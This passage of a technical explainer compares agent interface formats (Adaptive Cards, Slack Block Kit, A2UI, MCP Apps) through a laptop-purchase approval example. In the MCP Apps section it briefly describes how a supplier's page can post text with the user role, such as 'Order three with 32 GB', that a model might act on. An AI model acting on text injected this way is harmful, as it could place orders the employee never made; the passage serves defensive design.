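    { "type": "TextBlock", "text": "Total: 3,600 EUR" },
    { "type": "Input.Text", "id": "comment", "placeholder": "Comment" }
  ],
  "actions": [
    { "type": "Action.Execute", "title": "Approve",
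      "verb": "approveOrder", "data": { "orderId": "ord-81" } },
    { "type": "Action.Execute", "title": "Refuse",
      "verb": "refuseOrder", "data": { "orderId": "ord-81" } }
  ]
}
```

When the manager types a comment and presses "Approve", Teams sends a request to the bot, the program behind the card. Microsoft's *Universal Action Model* gives its format, shortened here:

```json
{
  "type": "invoke",
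  "name": "adaptiveCard/action",
  "value": {
    "action": {
      "type": "Action.Execute",
      "verb": "approveOrder",
      "data": { "orderId": "ord-81", "comment": "Needed by Monday" }
    },
    "trigger": "manual"
  }
}
```

Teams has added the comment to the `data` that the card's author put in the button. The manager never sees the author's part of `data`, so a faulty card could show three laptops but submit the identifier of a different order. As with an AG-UI approval, the bot should check the order and the manager's authority against its own records before it buys anything. The bot then replies with a new card, such as "Approved, 3 laptops ordered", which Teams displays in place of the old one. The reply has the HTTP status 200 even if the bot couldn't carry out the request, so the client has to read a second status code inside the reply.

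Other managers may have the same card on their screens, so the card's author can add a refresh action. The host sends this action when it displays the card, with `trigger` set to `automatic`. Microsoft's example is an approval request that someone has already answered. In Teams, the author lists up to 60 people who get automatic refreshes, because a large channel could otherwise flood the bot with requests. Anyone else may still see an old "Approve" button, so the server still needs its protection against repeated approvals.

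### One card, several hosts

Microsoft promotes the format as one card for many applications. The buttons were the first thing to diverge. Bots in Teams used `Action.Submit`, Outlook used `Action.Http`, and Microsoft acknowledges that this fragmented the format. It introduced `Action.Execute` in version 1.4 of the schema to replace both. But Microsoft's *Adaptive Cards for Agent Design*, a guide from 2026, still lists different versions for different hosts, and Microsoft has a separate list that includes Cisco's chat application Webex Teams. Going by these lists, the laptop card would fare as follows:

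| Host | Schema version | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | 1.5 | The card with both buttons |
| Bot Framework Web Chat | 1.6 | The order, but no working buttons |
| Cisco Webex Teams | 1.2 | Only the fallback text |
| Outlook | 1.0 to 1.2 | The fallback text at best, as Outlook also requires a sender identifier |

Microsoft's *Adaptive Card Renderer Specification* requires an application that supports only older versions to show the fallback text instead of the card. A card's author can avoid this by declaring version 1.2 and giving each `Action.Execute` button an `Action.Submit` as its substitute, which Microsoft recommends for older copies of Teams. The bot then can't return a new card, so a manager who has approved the order would still see the button and might press it again.

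Declaring a low version creates another risk, because the application must drop any element whose type it doesn't recognise and draw the rest. This is sensible for a restaurant photo, but in an approval it can remove a fact that would have changed the decision. In 2025 Microsoft's applications gained badges, which are short labels on a coloured background. If the card marked the laptops as "Non-returnable" with a badge, an older host could omit the badge and still show "Approve".

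Microsoft's *Schema Explorer* lists a way to prevent this. Since version 1.2, an element can have a fallback, which the host uses when it can't draw the element or something inside it. The author can put the badge and the buttons in one container, with a fallback sentence that directs the manager to the purchasing app. A host that can't draw the badge should then hide the buttons too. The author has to plan for this and test it, because Microsoft warns that unsupported elements "might fail silently or render incorrectly".

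### Block Kit and the limits of one host

Slack's format, Block Kit, works only in Slack, so an author doesn't have to compare hosts. A message contains a list of typed blocks in the order they appear on screen. For the laptop order, one block would hold the text and another the two buttons, each with an `action_id` such as `approve_order` and the value `ord-81`. When the manager clicks one, Slack sends the app a `block_actions` payload.

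Some of these messages don't signal a decision. According to Slack's *block_actions payload*, a checkbox triggers one each time someone ticks or unticks it, and a date picker triggers one when it closes. If the form had a checkbox for express delivery, the server would receive a message when someone ticked it, before the manager had approved anything, so the server must act only on `approve_order`.

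Slack signs these requests with a secret that it shares with the app's developer. The signature covers both the time and the content of the request, so the server can also refuse a click that is too old. It shows that the request came from Slack, but the company itself has to check whether the manager was entitled to approve 3,600 euros.

Slack also limits the size of a card. Slack's *Block Kit* allows 50 blocks in a message and 100 in a pop-up window or an app's home tab. Buttons have limits too, which matter to anyone who wants to store an order in one. Workato's *Block kit in Workbot for Slack* explains that Workato's bot puts its command and inputs in a single button field, where spaces count towards the limit and the bot reserves nine characters for itself. Storing a short identifier instead of the order avoids the problem and keeps the price and quantity out of a message that passes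 through someone else's system.

If a Slack message has top-level text, screen readers read that and skip the blocks. A manager using a screen reader might hear only "New request" while a colleague sees an order for three laptops and the total. The message's author can repeat the whole order in the top-level text, or leave that text out so that Slack tries to build it from the blocks.

### When the vocabulary is too small

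Microsoft designed Adaptive Cards under the motto "When in doubt, keep it out", reasoning that it's easier to add a feature later than to live with a mistake. Until a feature is added, card authors have to work without it. *Introducing the Adaptive Cards documentation hub and new Adaptive Cards updates* (2025) announced charts for cards in Microsoft's own applications, which arrived only around the start of 2025. Before then, someone who wanted to show a manager a laptop's price history could send a picture of a chart or a link to one. But a picture keeps the author's colours when the host switches to dark mode, and a link takes the manager out of the conversation. Microsoft tells designers to send people to the full application for complex interactions, and Slack's example of a holiday request ends with a link to view it.

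Adding components makes work easier for interface authors but can break older apps. Redwood, a system from the payments company Cash App, raises an error by default when it encounters something unknown. *The Evolution of Config-Driven (Server-Driven) UI Frameworks*, a study by Google employees, examined 730 changes to the component definitions of Redwood and three other open-source systems. Of these changes, 61.4% only added something, while 38.1% removed a definition or changed its type. The share of breaking changes fell significantly over time only in Redwood, from 73.3% in the first half of its history to 25.0% in the second. These figures count code changes and don't measure how many users saw a broken screen.

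Someone also has to maintain the conversions for old apps. In an earlier version of the study, Singh, Ahlawat and colleagues sketch a server that sends a rich carousel to the newest apps, a horizontal list to older ones, a vertical list to those before that, and a banner saying "Update your app" to the rest. The work grows with the number of app versions times the number of components. Thoughtworks' *Server-driven UI* warns that a company can end up with a "god-protocol" that is difficult to maintain, and recommends the technique only for the parts of an application that change often. Yelp limits its system in much the same way. A2UI, a later system, addresses the same problem with its catalog.

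### Agents in Teams and Slack

Agents now use both card formats. In February 2025 Microsoft called Adaptive Cards "the UI building blocks for agent and bot interactions" and showed an agent that turned sales records from a database into charts. Microsoft's 2026 design guide covers cards used as answers in Copilot Chat, including approval cards.

Slack has gone further and added features for the agent's work. An agent session is a thread with a status, such as "processing" or "suspended", and a button that lets the user interrupt the agent. Messages can grow while the agent works, and newer blocks display charts, warnings and tasks. AG-UI has no message for requesting cancellation, so the stop button offers something AG-UI lacks, but only for agents that run in Slack. Neither company says how many agents use these features.

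According to Connell's developer's guide, *What are MCP Apps?*, Microsoft 365 Copilot added support for MCP Apps in April 2026 for interfaces that Adaptive Cards can't express. The supplier's laptop configurator would be one such interface. The guide also discusses when to use MCP Apps instead of Adaptive Cards.

### When a model composes the card

Microsoft's guide assumes that the agent controls the data and decisions while a designer controls the card's layout. But a model can also write the whole card. Microsoft's *Adaptive Card Generation*, a blog post about the agent-building tool Copilot Studio, describes asking a model for a card decorated with food emojis and pasting the result into an agent. The post then proposes letting the model write cards during the conversation instead, but leaves open whether anyone needs this.

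Skipping that step means that nobody reviews the card before users see it. Yelp's developers check a changed view by hand on each platform, and Yelp wants automated previews because it finds this cumbersome. Nobody can do that for a card that a model wrote two seconds ago, so software has to check the card against the version that the host supports and send plain text if it fails.

A converter can fix some problems. assistant-ui's *Slack Block Kit* documents one that translates between Slack's blocks and the library's own format for generated interfaces. When it reads Slack's blocks, it skips any it doesn't recognise and issues a warning. It also reserves a field called `$input` for what the person selected, and discards any `$input` already in the button's data. Without this rule, a model could write "supplier B" into a button in advance, and the server might treat it as the manager's choice.

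A card can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because no card schema can detect text that doesn't match the order or a "Refuse" button that the model left out. The purchasing server can avoid both errors by writing the quantity, price and buttons itself from the stored order, and letting the model fill in only a field for its reasons.

Models also produce a card piece by piece, but an ordinary JSON parser has to wait for the last bracket. Yelp's format, in which a short layout refers to separate components, is better suited to drawing a card gradually, though Yelp chose it to save space and make responses easier to read. When a card is drawn gradually, a user could click "Approve" before seeing that the laptops are non-returnable, so the front end should keep the button inactive until the whole card has arrived.

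Even when the cards are correct, their layout can differ each time. A manager who approves ten orders a day learns where the total and the reject button are, so rearranging the card for every order causes errors. Microsoft's templates separate a card's layout from its data, which lets a developer design the approval once and test it in each host, while the agent supplies only the values. Letting the model compose the layout makes more sense earlier in the purchase, when the employee asks to compare laptops by weight and battery life and no developer has prepared a screen for that. The employee can reread a clumsy table, but a misplaced button on the approval could cost the company 3,600 euros.

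## Interfaces described as data: A2UI

Developers usually prepare an Adaptive Card or a Slack message in advance. Google designed A2UI for agents that compose an interface during a conversation, including agents that belong to another company. Suppose the purchasing agent consults the laptop supplier's sales agent, which needs to ask the employee for a keyboard layout. The sales agent has no access to the purchasing application's screen, but it could send a web page with its own code for the application to show in an iframe. According to @IT's Japanese report on the launch, *Google、AIがUIを自動生成する時代に備えたプロトコル「A2UI」をオープンソース化*, Google objects that such pages are slow, rarely match the application around them and complicate security. With A2UI, the sales agent sends only a description of the question, and the application draws it with code it already has.

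### The laptop order as a card

A2UI calls the software that draws the interface a renderer, and an area of the screen that an agent can fill, such as one card, a surface. The company's own agent could ask for approval of the laptop order with this message:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "order-81",
    "catalogId": "purchasing-catalog-1",
    "components": [
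      { "id": "root", "component": "Column",
        "children": ["offer", "quantity", "approve"] },
      { "id": "offer", "component": "Text", "text": { "@path": "/offer" } },
      { "id": "quantity", "component": "TextField", "label": "Quantity",
        "value": { "@path": "/quantity" }, "variant": "number" },
      { "id": "approve", "component": "Button", "child": "approve_label",
        "variant": "primary",
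        "action": { "event": {
          "name": "approveOrder",
          "context": { "orderId": "ord-81", "quantity": { "@path": "/quantity" } }
        } } },
      { "id": "approve_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Approve" }
    ],
    "dataModel": { "offer": "Laptop, 1,200 EUR each", "quantity": "3" }
  }
}
```

The employee sees the offer, a quantity field and a button. (A real card would also need a button to refuse the offer.) The components form a flat list, and the column and the button refer to their contents by `id`. Exactly one component must have the `id` `root`, and the renderer starts there.

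The offer and the quantity are in the data model, a record that belongs to the surface. Each `@path` binds a component to a place in that record. The text only reads its value, while the quantity field also writes to it. When the employee changes the 3 to a 2, the renderer updates the record at once, along with any other component bound to the same place. The agent doesn't learn of the change until the employee presses "Approve". The renderer then looks up the current quantity and sends it:

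```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "action": {
    "name": "approveOrder",
    "surfaceId": "order-81",
    "sourceComponentId": "approve",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-02T09:14:00Z",
    "context": { "orderId": "ord-81", "quantity": "2" }
  }
}
```

The text field stores the quantity as text, so the server has to convert it to a number before checking it. If the agent paused through an AG-UI interrupt, the front end also has to turn this action into a resume entry. Version 1.0 allows a signature in the action's metadata, but developers have to agree on its format themselves.

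The card works only if the quantity's path appears both in the field and in the button's context. Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)* warns that the context otherwise arrives empty. It would be worse if the model wrote `"3"` in the context instead of the path. The screen would show two laptops, the server would receive an approval for three, and no schema would reject the card, because the context allows fixed values.

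Three other messages change or remove a surface:

| Message | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `updateComponents` | Adds components, or replaces those with the same `id` | "2 laptops ordered" in place of the button |
| `updateDataModel` | Replaces the value at one path | A new price in `/offer` |
| `deleteSurface` | Removes the surface and its data | The card disappears |

An update to `/offer` does not change the employee's quantity. But if the agent omits the path, the new value replaces the whole data model, including the employee's edit.

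### Why the list is flat

In A2UI's list, each component is complete by itself. The model can write `root` with the names of its children and then describe the children one at a time, in any order. To change the order card's quantity field later, it sends that one component again. A web page instead nests its elements, so a column contains a button, which contains its label. A model that wrote the order card this way would have to write everything inside the column before closing it, and close all the brackets in the right order.

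A flat list also lets the renderer start early. It can draw the column as soon as `root` arrives and use placeholders for the rest. The agent's software has to extract finished components from JSON that the model is still writing. The software kit announced in Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) does this.

The drawback is that a reference can point to a component that doesn't exist. According to Genkit, models' most common mistake is putting a label where an identifier belongs. In the laptop card, this would be `"child": "Approve"` instead of `"child": "approve_label"`.

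A card sent in several messages can also lose part of its content. Under A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension*, which covers A2UI messages sent over A2A, a receiver that can't apply one message in a list reports the error and continues with the next. If the second message is faulty, the card could appear without its "Non-returnable" notice, much as an older host can drop a badge. An approval card should fit into one `createSurface` message, which the renderer applies as a whole or not at all.

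### What the agent may use

A catalog is a file that describes each available component and its properties in JSON Schema. A2UI's basic catalog has 18 components, including text, images, sliders and date pickers. Google called it the "standard" catalog until version 0.9, then renamed it because front-end developers already have their own components and don't want new ones.

`purchasing-catalog-1` would be the company's own catalog, with the basic components and any others the company needs for purchasing. It could include an `OrderApproval` component that accepts only an order's identifier and takes everything else from the application. This would give the approval the same protection as a fixed card template.

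The application tells the agent which catalogs it supports. Over A2A, it has to include the list with every message, and if a message lacks the list, the agent must reply without A2UI. Over MCP, one declaration can cover the whole session. A catalog's identifier often looks like a web address, but there may be nothing to download there, so the developers on both sides need the catalog beforehand. The application can also send a new catalog along with its list if both sides support this.

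A surface can combine components from several catalogs. The renderer looks up each component in the catalog specified for it, or in the surface's default catalog if none is specified. It doesn't search the application's other catalogs, so a component with the right name but the wrong catalog doesn't appear.

### Rejecting and repairing a card

Most agents that use A2UI receive the catalog and some examples in their prompt, but nothing forces the model to follow them. A2UI's specification therefore recommends checking the output before showing it and sending any error back to the model. An error message gives the location of the fault and a short reason, such as "Expected stringOrPath, got integer".

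By default, Genkit drops an invalid card and logs a warning for the developer, so the employee might read "Please approve the order below" with nothing below it. In strict mode, the whole turn fails, which is better for an approval because the application can report the failure. Genkit's Dart version first asks the model to repair the card, at most once per faulty card and three times per response, with a total limit of 30 seconds. A repaired card appears at the end of the response instead of where the model wrote it.

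As with other card formats, these checks don't cover the content, so they would accept an image hosted on a server that records who loads it. Genkit relies on the application to make such values safe and to limit where images may come from.

### Functions, and what they reveal

The laptop card shows no total, and the basic catalog can't calculate one. It has functions for formatting currency, checking a number's range and combining conditions, but none for multiplication. The company could add a function called `orderTotal` to its application and catalog, and the agent could then put this component on the card:

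```json
{ "id": "total", "component": "Text",
  "text": { "@call": "orderTotal",
            "args": { "quantity": { "@path": "/quantity" }, "unitPrice": 1200 } } }
```

When the employee changes the quantity to two, the total changes to 2,400 euros without a message to the agent. The agent supplies the function's name and arguments, and the code stays in the application. Functions can also check what the employee enters. If a check attached to the "Approve" button fails, for example because the quantity is zero, the renderer disables the button.

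Since version 1.0, the agent and the renderer can also call functions on each other's side:

| Caller | Where the function runs | Example | What leaves the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card | In the application | Calculate the total | Nothing |
| The agent | In the application | Read the screen's resolution | The result |
| The card | On the agent's side | Check the supplier's stock | The arguments |

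An agent can call only the application functions that the catalog opens to agents, and by default the catalog opens none. Some functions, such as opening a web page, require a click by the user, so the agent can't trigger them itself. A function that the agent calls also can't access the data on any card. The company still has to consider what each open function returns. For example, a function that returns the employee's location would give it to every agent that the application lets use the catalog.

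Calls to the agent's side are easier to overlook because they look the same on the card as local ones. If the renderer can't find a function in the application, A2UI requires it to assume the agent has the function and send the call there. An older release of the purchasing application without `orderTotal` would therefore send the quantity and price to the server. The same rule applies to checks on input fields. Typing doesn't normally send messages, but a field with a check that runs on the agent's side could send its contents before the employee presses anything.

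If such a call fails, the effect depends on where the card uses the function. A total would be left blank, and the employee could still press "Approve". A check whose call fails counts as an invalid entry, so attaching a check to the button is the safer way to make approval depend on a server's answer.

### Sending the whole data model

An agent can also set `sendDataModel` to true when it creates a surface. The renderer then attaches the surface's full data model to every message it sends to that agent. Google added this option in version 0.9 so that a person and an agent can edit the same material, such as a travel plan or an order with many lines. If a button's context mistakenly omits a value, such as the quantity in an order, the agent still receives it in the data model.

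But the employee may not realise how much the agent receives. Suppose the employee types "we could pay 1,300 if necessary" in the card's comment field but doesn't submit it. If the employee then asks in the chat when the laptops would arrive, the renderer sends the comment along with the question. That would be harmless with the company's own agent, but if the agent is the supplier's, the supplier could learn that the company would pay more. The renderer sends the data only to the agent that created the surface, which doesn't help if the supplier's agent made the card. A developer should turn the option on only for surfaces where the agent needs everything the user enters.

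### From 0.8 to 1.0

The component that shows the offer looked different in each main version:

| Version | The same component |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | `{"id":"offer","component":{"Text":{"text":{"path":"/offer"}}}}` |
| 0.9 | `{"id":"offer","component":"Text","text":{"path":"/offer"}}` |
| 1.0 | `{"id":"offer","component":"Text","text":{"@path":"/offer"}}` |

Google designed version 0.8 for structured output, a mode in which the model provider's software forces a model's answer to fit a schema. These schemas support only a limited range of structures, so 0.8 wrapped each component and wrote data as lists of keys and typed values. According to A2UI's *Evolution Guide*, which covers the change to version 0.9, models often had trouble with this format. Version 0.9 instead uses ordinary JSON, which is common in models' training data, and puts the schema in the prompt. This makes it easier for the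 model to violate the schema, so 0.9 also introduced the standard error message for invalid cards.

Besides the new function calls, version 1.0 let an agent create a complete card in a single message. It also changed the key that marks a binding from `path` to `@path`, because a 0.9 renderer could treat ordinary data as a binding if it had a key called `path`, as a record about a file might. A2UI's *Evolution Guide v0.9.1 → v1.0* warns developers not to replace every `path` with `@path`, because `updateDataModel` still has a field called `path`. Catalogs written for 0.9 need changes to work with 1.0.

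The new version also requires renderers to pass labels to screen readers, and an agent can supply a label that differs from the visible text. A separate label helps when a button shows only an icon. But if an agent labelled the "Approve" button "View order", an employee using a screen reader could approve the purchase by mistake.

The documentation is not yet consistent. An October copy of A2UI's specification gives the version as `v1.0`, while A2UI's later text on A2A gives it as `1.0`. The sample client in Genkit's guide also assumes that newer software development kits use `@checks` and `@accessibility`, where the October copy has `checks` and `accessibility`. The laptop card uses none of these fields, but a developer who adds a check should look up the spelling for the installed version.

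### The cost of generating a card

Among these sources, only Angular Architects' *A2UI with a DSL* gives a measurement of A2UI's token use, and it comes from one developer's project. The project's dashboard needed more than 43,000 input tokens, even though the prompt didn't contain the full specification or schema. Generating the description was the slow and expensive part, and the author switched to a more compact language. A dashboard needs more examples than an approval card, so the figure doesn't apply to the laptop order. Neither the specification nor Genkit's guide reports how often models produce valid cards or how long users wait for them.

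Google has a compact notation of its own, A2UI Express, which Genkit's Dart version uses by default. The model writes Express, and Genkit translates it into A2UI's JSON before sending it to the application. The "Approve" button and its label become one line:

```text
approve = Button(Text("Approve"), "primary", Event("approveOrder", {orderId: "ord-81", quantity: $/quantity}))
```

This takes 110 characters, compared with 247 for the two components in JSON without spaces. The saving in tokens may differ, and Genkit says only that Express uses "far fewer". Express shortens what the model writes, but the prompt still has to explain the catalog and the notation. Express also omits property names, so the meaning of each value depends on its position. If a developer reordered a component's properties in the catalog, a model that followed an old example could put a price where the quantity belongs.

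Genkit also keeps the Express text in the conversation's history, which lets the model change a card from an earlier turn without writing it again. *Software as Content* (2026) criticises A2UI and similar protocols for resetting the interface each turn and making the user type another message to continue. Whether a surface lasts depends more on the application than on the protocol. The criticism applies to an agent that makes a new card every turn, but A2UI's update messages can change an existing surface, and a button can start the next turn without typing.

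### Alternatives and products

Other formats also describe interfaces as data. AG-UI's documentation lists Open-JSON-UI, which is based on a format OpenAI developed for its own use. Vercel's json-render library draws interfaces from JSON and can also render A2UI messages. In April, Google described that support as a proof of concept.

Atlassian is bringing A2UI to Jira, its software for tracking work. According to 凤凰网科技, a team can assign a task to an agent, which asks for missing details or a decision through a card inside the task. A purchasing team, for example, could answer a question about laptops in the card without opening a chat. Alation's charts can show the database query and the data behind them, so readers can check a figure without relying on the agent's summary. Google's Gemini Enterprise lets companies register their own A2UI agents. Motwani also names Bloomberg among the companies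 building with the protocol. These accounts come from Google and its partners and don't include user numbers.

Support for A2UI still varies by platform and programming language. In *Rendering AI agent generated UI using Jetpack Compose A2UI and Koog*, O'Reilly (2026) added A2UI to a sample climate data application that runs on several platforms. Google's Android renderer, then in alpha, could draw the agent's cards, but the libraries worked only on Android, so the other versions of the application continued to show text. On the server side, Genkit's Dart version produces A2UI 1.0 by default, while its JavaScript, Go and Python versions still produce 0.9.

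## Interfaces delivered as web pages: MCP Apps

An A2UI card can contain only components from the application's catalog. If the laptop supplier wanted to show a machine from every side, or apply its own rules about which memory fits which processor, each application would first need a component that could do this. With MCP Apps, the supplier instead delivers a web page with its own code, and the host shows the page in the conversation. The specification calls this page a View.

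### From two formats to one

Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef created MCP-UI, in which a tool returned the page together with its result. The supplier's server could write its offers into HTML and send it back, which was convenient for the server's developer. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, MCP-UI's adopters included Shopify, Hugging Face and Postman.

OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT, also used MCP but had its own names for many of the same things. ChatGPT gave each page a `window.openai` object. The page read the tool's arguments from `window.openai.toolInput` and called tools with `window.openai.callTool`. A supplier that wanted its configurator in both ChatGPT and an MCP-UI host had to maintain two versions or write an adapter.

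*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches in one specification. The stable text, from January 2026, is in the official `ext-apps` repository. *SEP-1865* dates the Apps SDK to November 2025, but OpenAI announced the developer preview on 6 October in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). OpenAI extended apps to business and education customers on 13 November, which may explain the mistake.

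The joint specification requires a server to declare its pages in advance and to name the right one in the tool's description. The Apps SDK already linked tools to pages in a similar way. Salomon and colleagues explain that this lets the host load a page before the tool runs and keep it for later calls that need only new data. The host can also inspect the HTML before anyone sees it, whereas a page that arrives with each result may be different every time. Salomon and colleagues also considered declaring pages in advance but returning a link with each result, and deferred that option because it would slow loading.

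Declaring a page lets the host inspect it, but the host doesn't have to. Even after inspection, a configurator can display any text that the supplier's server sends later. For developers, the main drawback is that one page has to handle every result its tool can return.

The specification also accepts only complete HTML documents. A supplier with a configurator on its website would have found it easier to send the URL, which MCP-UI allowed. Salomon and colleagues deferred support for URLs because of concerns about what the model could see of such a site, and because hosts can't take screenshots of it or easily review it.

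### The life of a laptop configurator

Suppose the employee asks a chat assistant for three laptops, and the assistant is connected to the supplier's MCP server. The server's list of tools includes this one:

```json
{
  "name": "configure_laptops",
  "description": "Configure laptops and show the price",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "model": { "type": "string" },
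      "quantity": { "type": "integer" }
    }
  },
  "_meta": {
    "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://laptop-shop/configurator" }
  }
}
```

The `ui://` address doesn't lead to a website. The host must request the page from the same MCP server with the method `resources/read`, and the server returns:

```json
{
  "contents": [{
    "uri": "ui://laptop-shop/configurator",
    "mimeType": "text/html;profile=mcp-app",
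    "text": "<!DOCTYPE html><html>...</html>",
    "_meta": {
      "ui": {
        "csp": { "resourceDomains": ["https://photos.laptop-shop.example"] },
        "prefersBorder": true
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `text` field contains the whole page. The `csp` field lists the outside addresses the page needs, in this case one for the laptop photos. The host must block all others. The tool must also return meaningful text, even to hosts that display the page.

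When the model calls `configure_laptops`, the host forwards the call to the supplier and can load the page in a sandboxed iframe at the same time. The page then sends `ui/initialize` with the display modes it supports. The host replies with its capabilities and with details such as the language, the available width and whether dark mode is on. The host must not send the page any requests or notifications until the page confirms with `ui/notifications/initialized`. One code sample in the specification calls the first message `initialize`, but the rest of the text uses `ui/initialize`, so developers shouldn't copy the name from that sample.

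The host can also send its colours, fonts and borders for the page to use. Salomon and colleagues left out spacing because layouts break when it changes. The supplier decides whether to use these styles to make its page resemble the assistant around it.

Next, the host passes in the tool's arguments. It may start while the model is still writing them, closing any open brackets to get valid JSON. If the model is about to ask for 30 laptops and has written `{"quantity": 3` so far, the page could briefly receive a quantity of three. The page can use these partial arguments for a preview but must not rely on them for anything critical. The host must then send the complete arguments, followed by the result:

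```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "ui/notifications/tool-result",
  "params": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "3 laptops at 1,200 EUR each, total 3,600 EUR" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "model": "LT-4471",
      "quantity": 3,
      "unitPrice": 1200,
      "returnable": false,
      "memoryOptions": [
        { "gb": 16, "surcharge": 0 },
        { "gb": 32, "surcharge": 90 }
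      ]
    }
  }
}
```

If someone or something cancels the call, the host must tell the page, which can then stop showing that it is loading.

The employee looks at the configurator and clicks on 32 GB of memory. The page asks the host to call another of the supplier's tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "price_configuration",
    "arguments": { "model": "LT-4471", "memoryGb": 32, "quantity": 3 }
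  }
}
```

The host forwards the request, and the page shows the new price of 1,290 euros each, or 3,870 in total. The model takes no part. The specification is inconsistent about how the price arrives. Its text describes an ordinary response numbered 7, but one of its diagrams shows the host sending the arguments and the result as notifications again. The text is probably right, because it allows only one notification with complete arguments, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* also shows an ordinary response.

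Before the host closes the page, it must send `ui/resource-teardown`, and it should wait for a reply so that the page can save its data. MCP Apps has no standard way to save and restore a page's state, so the supplier has to do this itself, for example by storing the configuration on its server. Storing it after every click would be safer, because a browser that crashes won't send the teardown message.

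### What a view can request

A view reaches the rest of the conversation only through messages to the host. Five of them do most of the work:

| Message | Laptop example | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | Get the price with 32 GB | Must reject the call if the tool isn't open to views; otherwise may forward it, block it or ask the person first |
| `ui/message` | "Compare this with the cheaper model" | Should add the text to the conversation; may ask for consent |
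| `ui/update-model-context` | "Selected: 3 laptops, 32 GB, 3,870 EUR" | Should give the text to the model in later turns; may wait for the next user message; may show it to the person |
| `ui/open-link` | Open the warranty terms | Should open the link in the person's browser or a new tab; can refuse |
| `ui/request-display-mode` | Fill the screen to compare machines | Must report the resulting mode; must not choose one that the view hasn't listed as supported |

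Most of these entries use "should" or "may", so two hosts can treat the same click differently and both comply with the specification. One might fetch the new price at once, while another might first ask the employee whether the page may call `price_configuration`. The supplier's developer has to write a page that still works when the host refuses the call.

`ui/message` prompts the model to respond. Its message has the role `user`, so text written by the supplier's code enters the conversation as if the employee had typed it. If the page posted "Order three with 32 GB", the model might act on it. Asking the employee first would prevent this, but the specification doesn't require it.

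`ui/update-model-context` leaves information for the model's next turn without prompting a response. Each update replaces the previous one from the same view, so if the configurator first sends "32 GB" and then "quantity: 2", the model may read only the quantity. The specification is slightly inconsistent, because it also says that hosts "may" overwrite the earlier update. A page that sends the complete selection every time works under either reading.

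A page can appear inline in the conversation, in full screen, or as a small window that stays visible while the person keeps chatting. VentureBeat described all three at the launch of the Apps SDK, where a course video was pinned to the top of the screen in a demonstration while the user chatted with ChatGPT about it. The supplier's page can request full screen, but the host controls how it is displayed, so the page must still work if it stays inline.

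Views can also read other resources on their server and write entries to the host's log. The January specification lets a view announce tools for the host to call, which could let the assistant change a setting in the configurator, but the specification doesn't define the messages for calling them.

### What the model doesn't see

A server can decide who may call each of its tools through a field called `visibility`:

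| `visibility` | Can the model call it? | Can the view call it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `["model", "app"]`, or no entry | Yes | Yes | `configure_laptops` |
| `["model"]` | Yes | No | `search_offers` |
| `["app"]` | No | Yes | `price_configuration` |

The host must leave tools marked only `app` out of the list it gives the model. This suits the tools behind refresh buttons and page numbers, which would otherwise take up space in the model's context. Only views from the same server connection can call such tools, so a competitor's page couldn't call this supplier's `price_configuration`.

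If the supplier adds a `place_order` tool and forgets the field, both the model and the page can call the tool by default. If the supplier marks it only `app`, the model can't call it, but the page's code can, and the `tools/call` request doesn't show whether the employee clicked anything.

A similar division applies to a tool's result. The text in `content` is for the model and for hosts without MCP Apps. The data in `structuredContent` is for the page, and Salomon and colleagues advise against adding it to the model's context. This keeps long tables out of the context, but the person and the model can then have different information about the same order.

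In the result above, only `structuredContent` contains the fact that the supplier won't take the laptops back. The employee might see "Non-returnable" on the page and ask in the chat whether there is any way around it. A model that has received only the price may be unable to interpret the question, or may give an answer that isn't based on the supplier's actual terms. The employee can also lack information that the model has, for example if the text mentions a six-week delivery time that the page doesn't show.

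The advice about `structuredContent` is listed under best practices, so hosts don't have to follow it. A supplier shouldn't put data in the field that the model must never see, or assume that the model has read what is there. Anything that both the person and the model need should be in both `content` and `structuredContent`.

The difference between what the page shows and what the model has received can grow with each click. After the employee selects 32 GB, the page shows 3,870 euros, but the last text sent to the model still lists 3,600. If the employee now types "order them", the model could order machines with 16 GB. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol launched MCP Apps, they wrote that the model sees what users do, but this is true only if the page reports the clicks and the host passes the reports to the model.

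The supplier's page should therefore send its complete selection with `ui/update-model-context` after every change. The host may wait until the employee's next message to pass the selection to the model, which is early enough if that message is "order them".

The supplier could also give each configuration an identifier, such as `cfg-12`, and have `place_order` accept only that. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends such identifiers for servers that need to keep information between calls, because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to the next. The server would then order whatever the employee last selected, even if the model missed the update. But the model might still describe the order wrongly, and the employee couldn't check the details in an approval prompt that shows only `cfg-12`. The safest design would use the identifier and repeat the quantity, memory and price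 next to it.

### Which hosts support it

In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed eight clients that supported MCP Apps: Claude on the web, Claude's desktop application, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Cursor, Goose, Postman and MCPJam. By July, it also listed Microsoft 365 Copilot, Archestra.AI and PostHog Code. The community maintains the matrix, and a tick doesn't show which display modes a host offers or when the host asks for consent.

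Support can differ even between products of the same company. swsd-mcp's *Client compatibility*, which reports one server developer's tests, found that views appeared in Claude's desktop and web applications. Claude Code showed only text, because it runs in a terminal and can't display web pages. The tools still worked, so an employee using Claude Code could order laptops but couldn't use the configurator.

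Hosts also differ because each must build or choose its own software to display views. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*, the official repository contains an example host but no supported one. A few hosts use MCP-UI's client software, which now follows the joint specification.

ChatGPT has the most visible additions of its own. OpenAI's changelog lists compatibility with MCP Apps under February 2026. The older `window.openai` functions still work, but OpenAI tells developers to use the shared messages wherever they exist:

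| Purpose | MCP Apps | Older ChatGPT form |
|---|---|---|
| Link a tool to a page | `_meta.ui.resourceUri` | `_meta["openai/outputTemplate"]` |
| Receive the result | `ui/notifications/tool-result` | `window.openai.toolOutput` |
| Call a tool | `tools/call` | `window.openai.callTool` |
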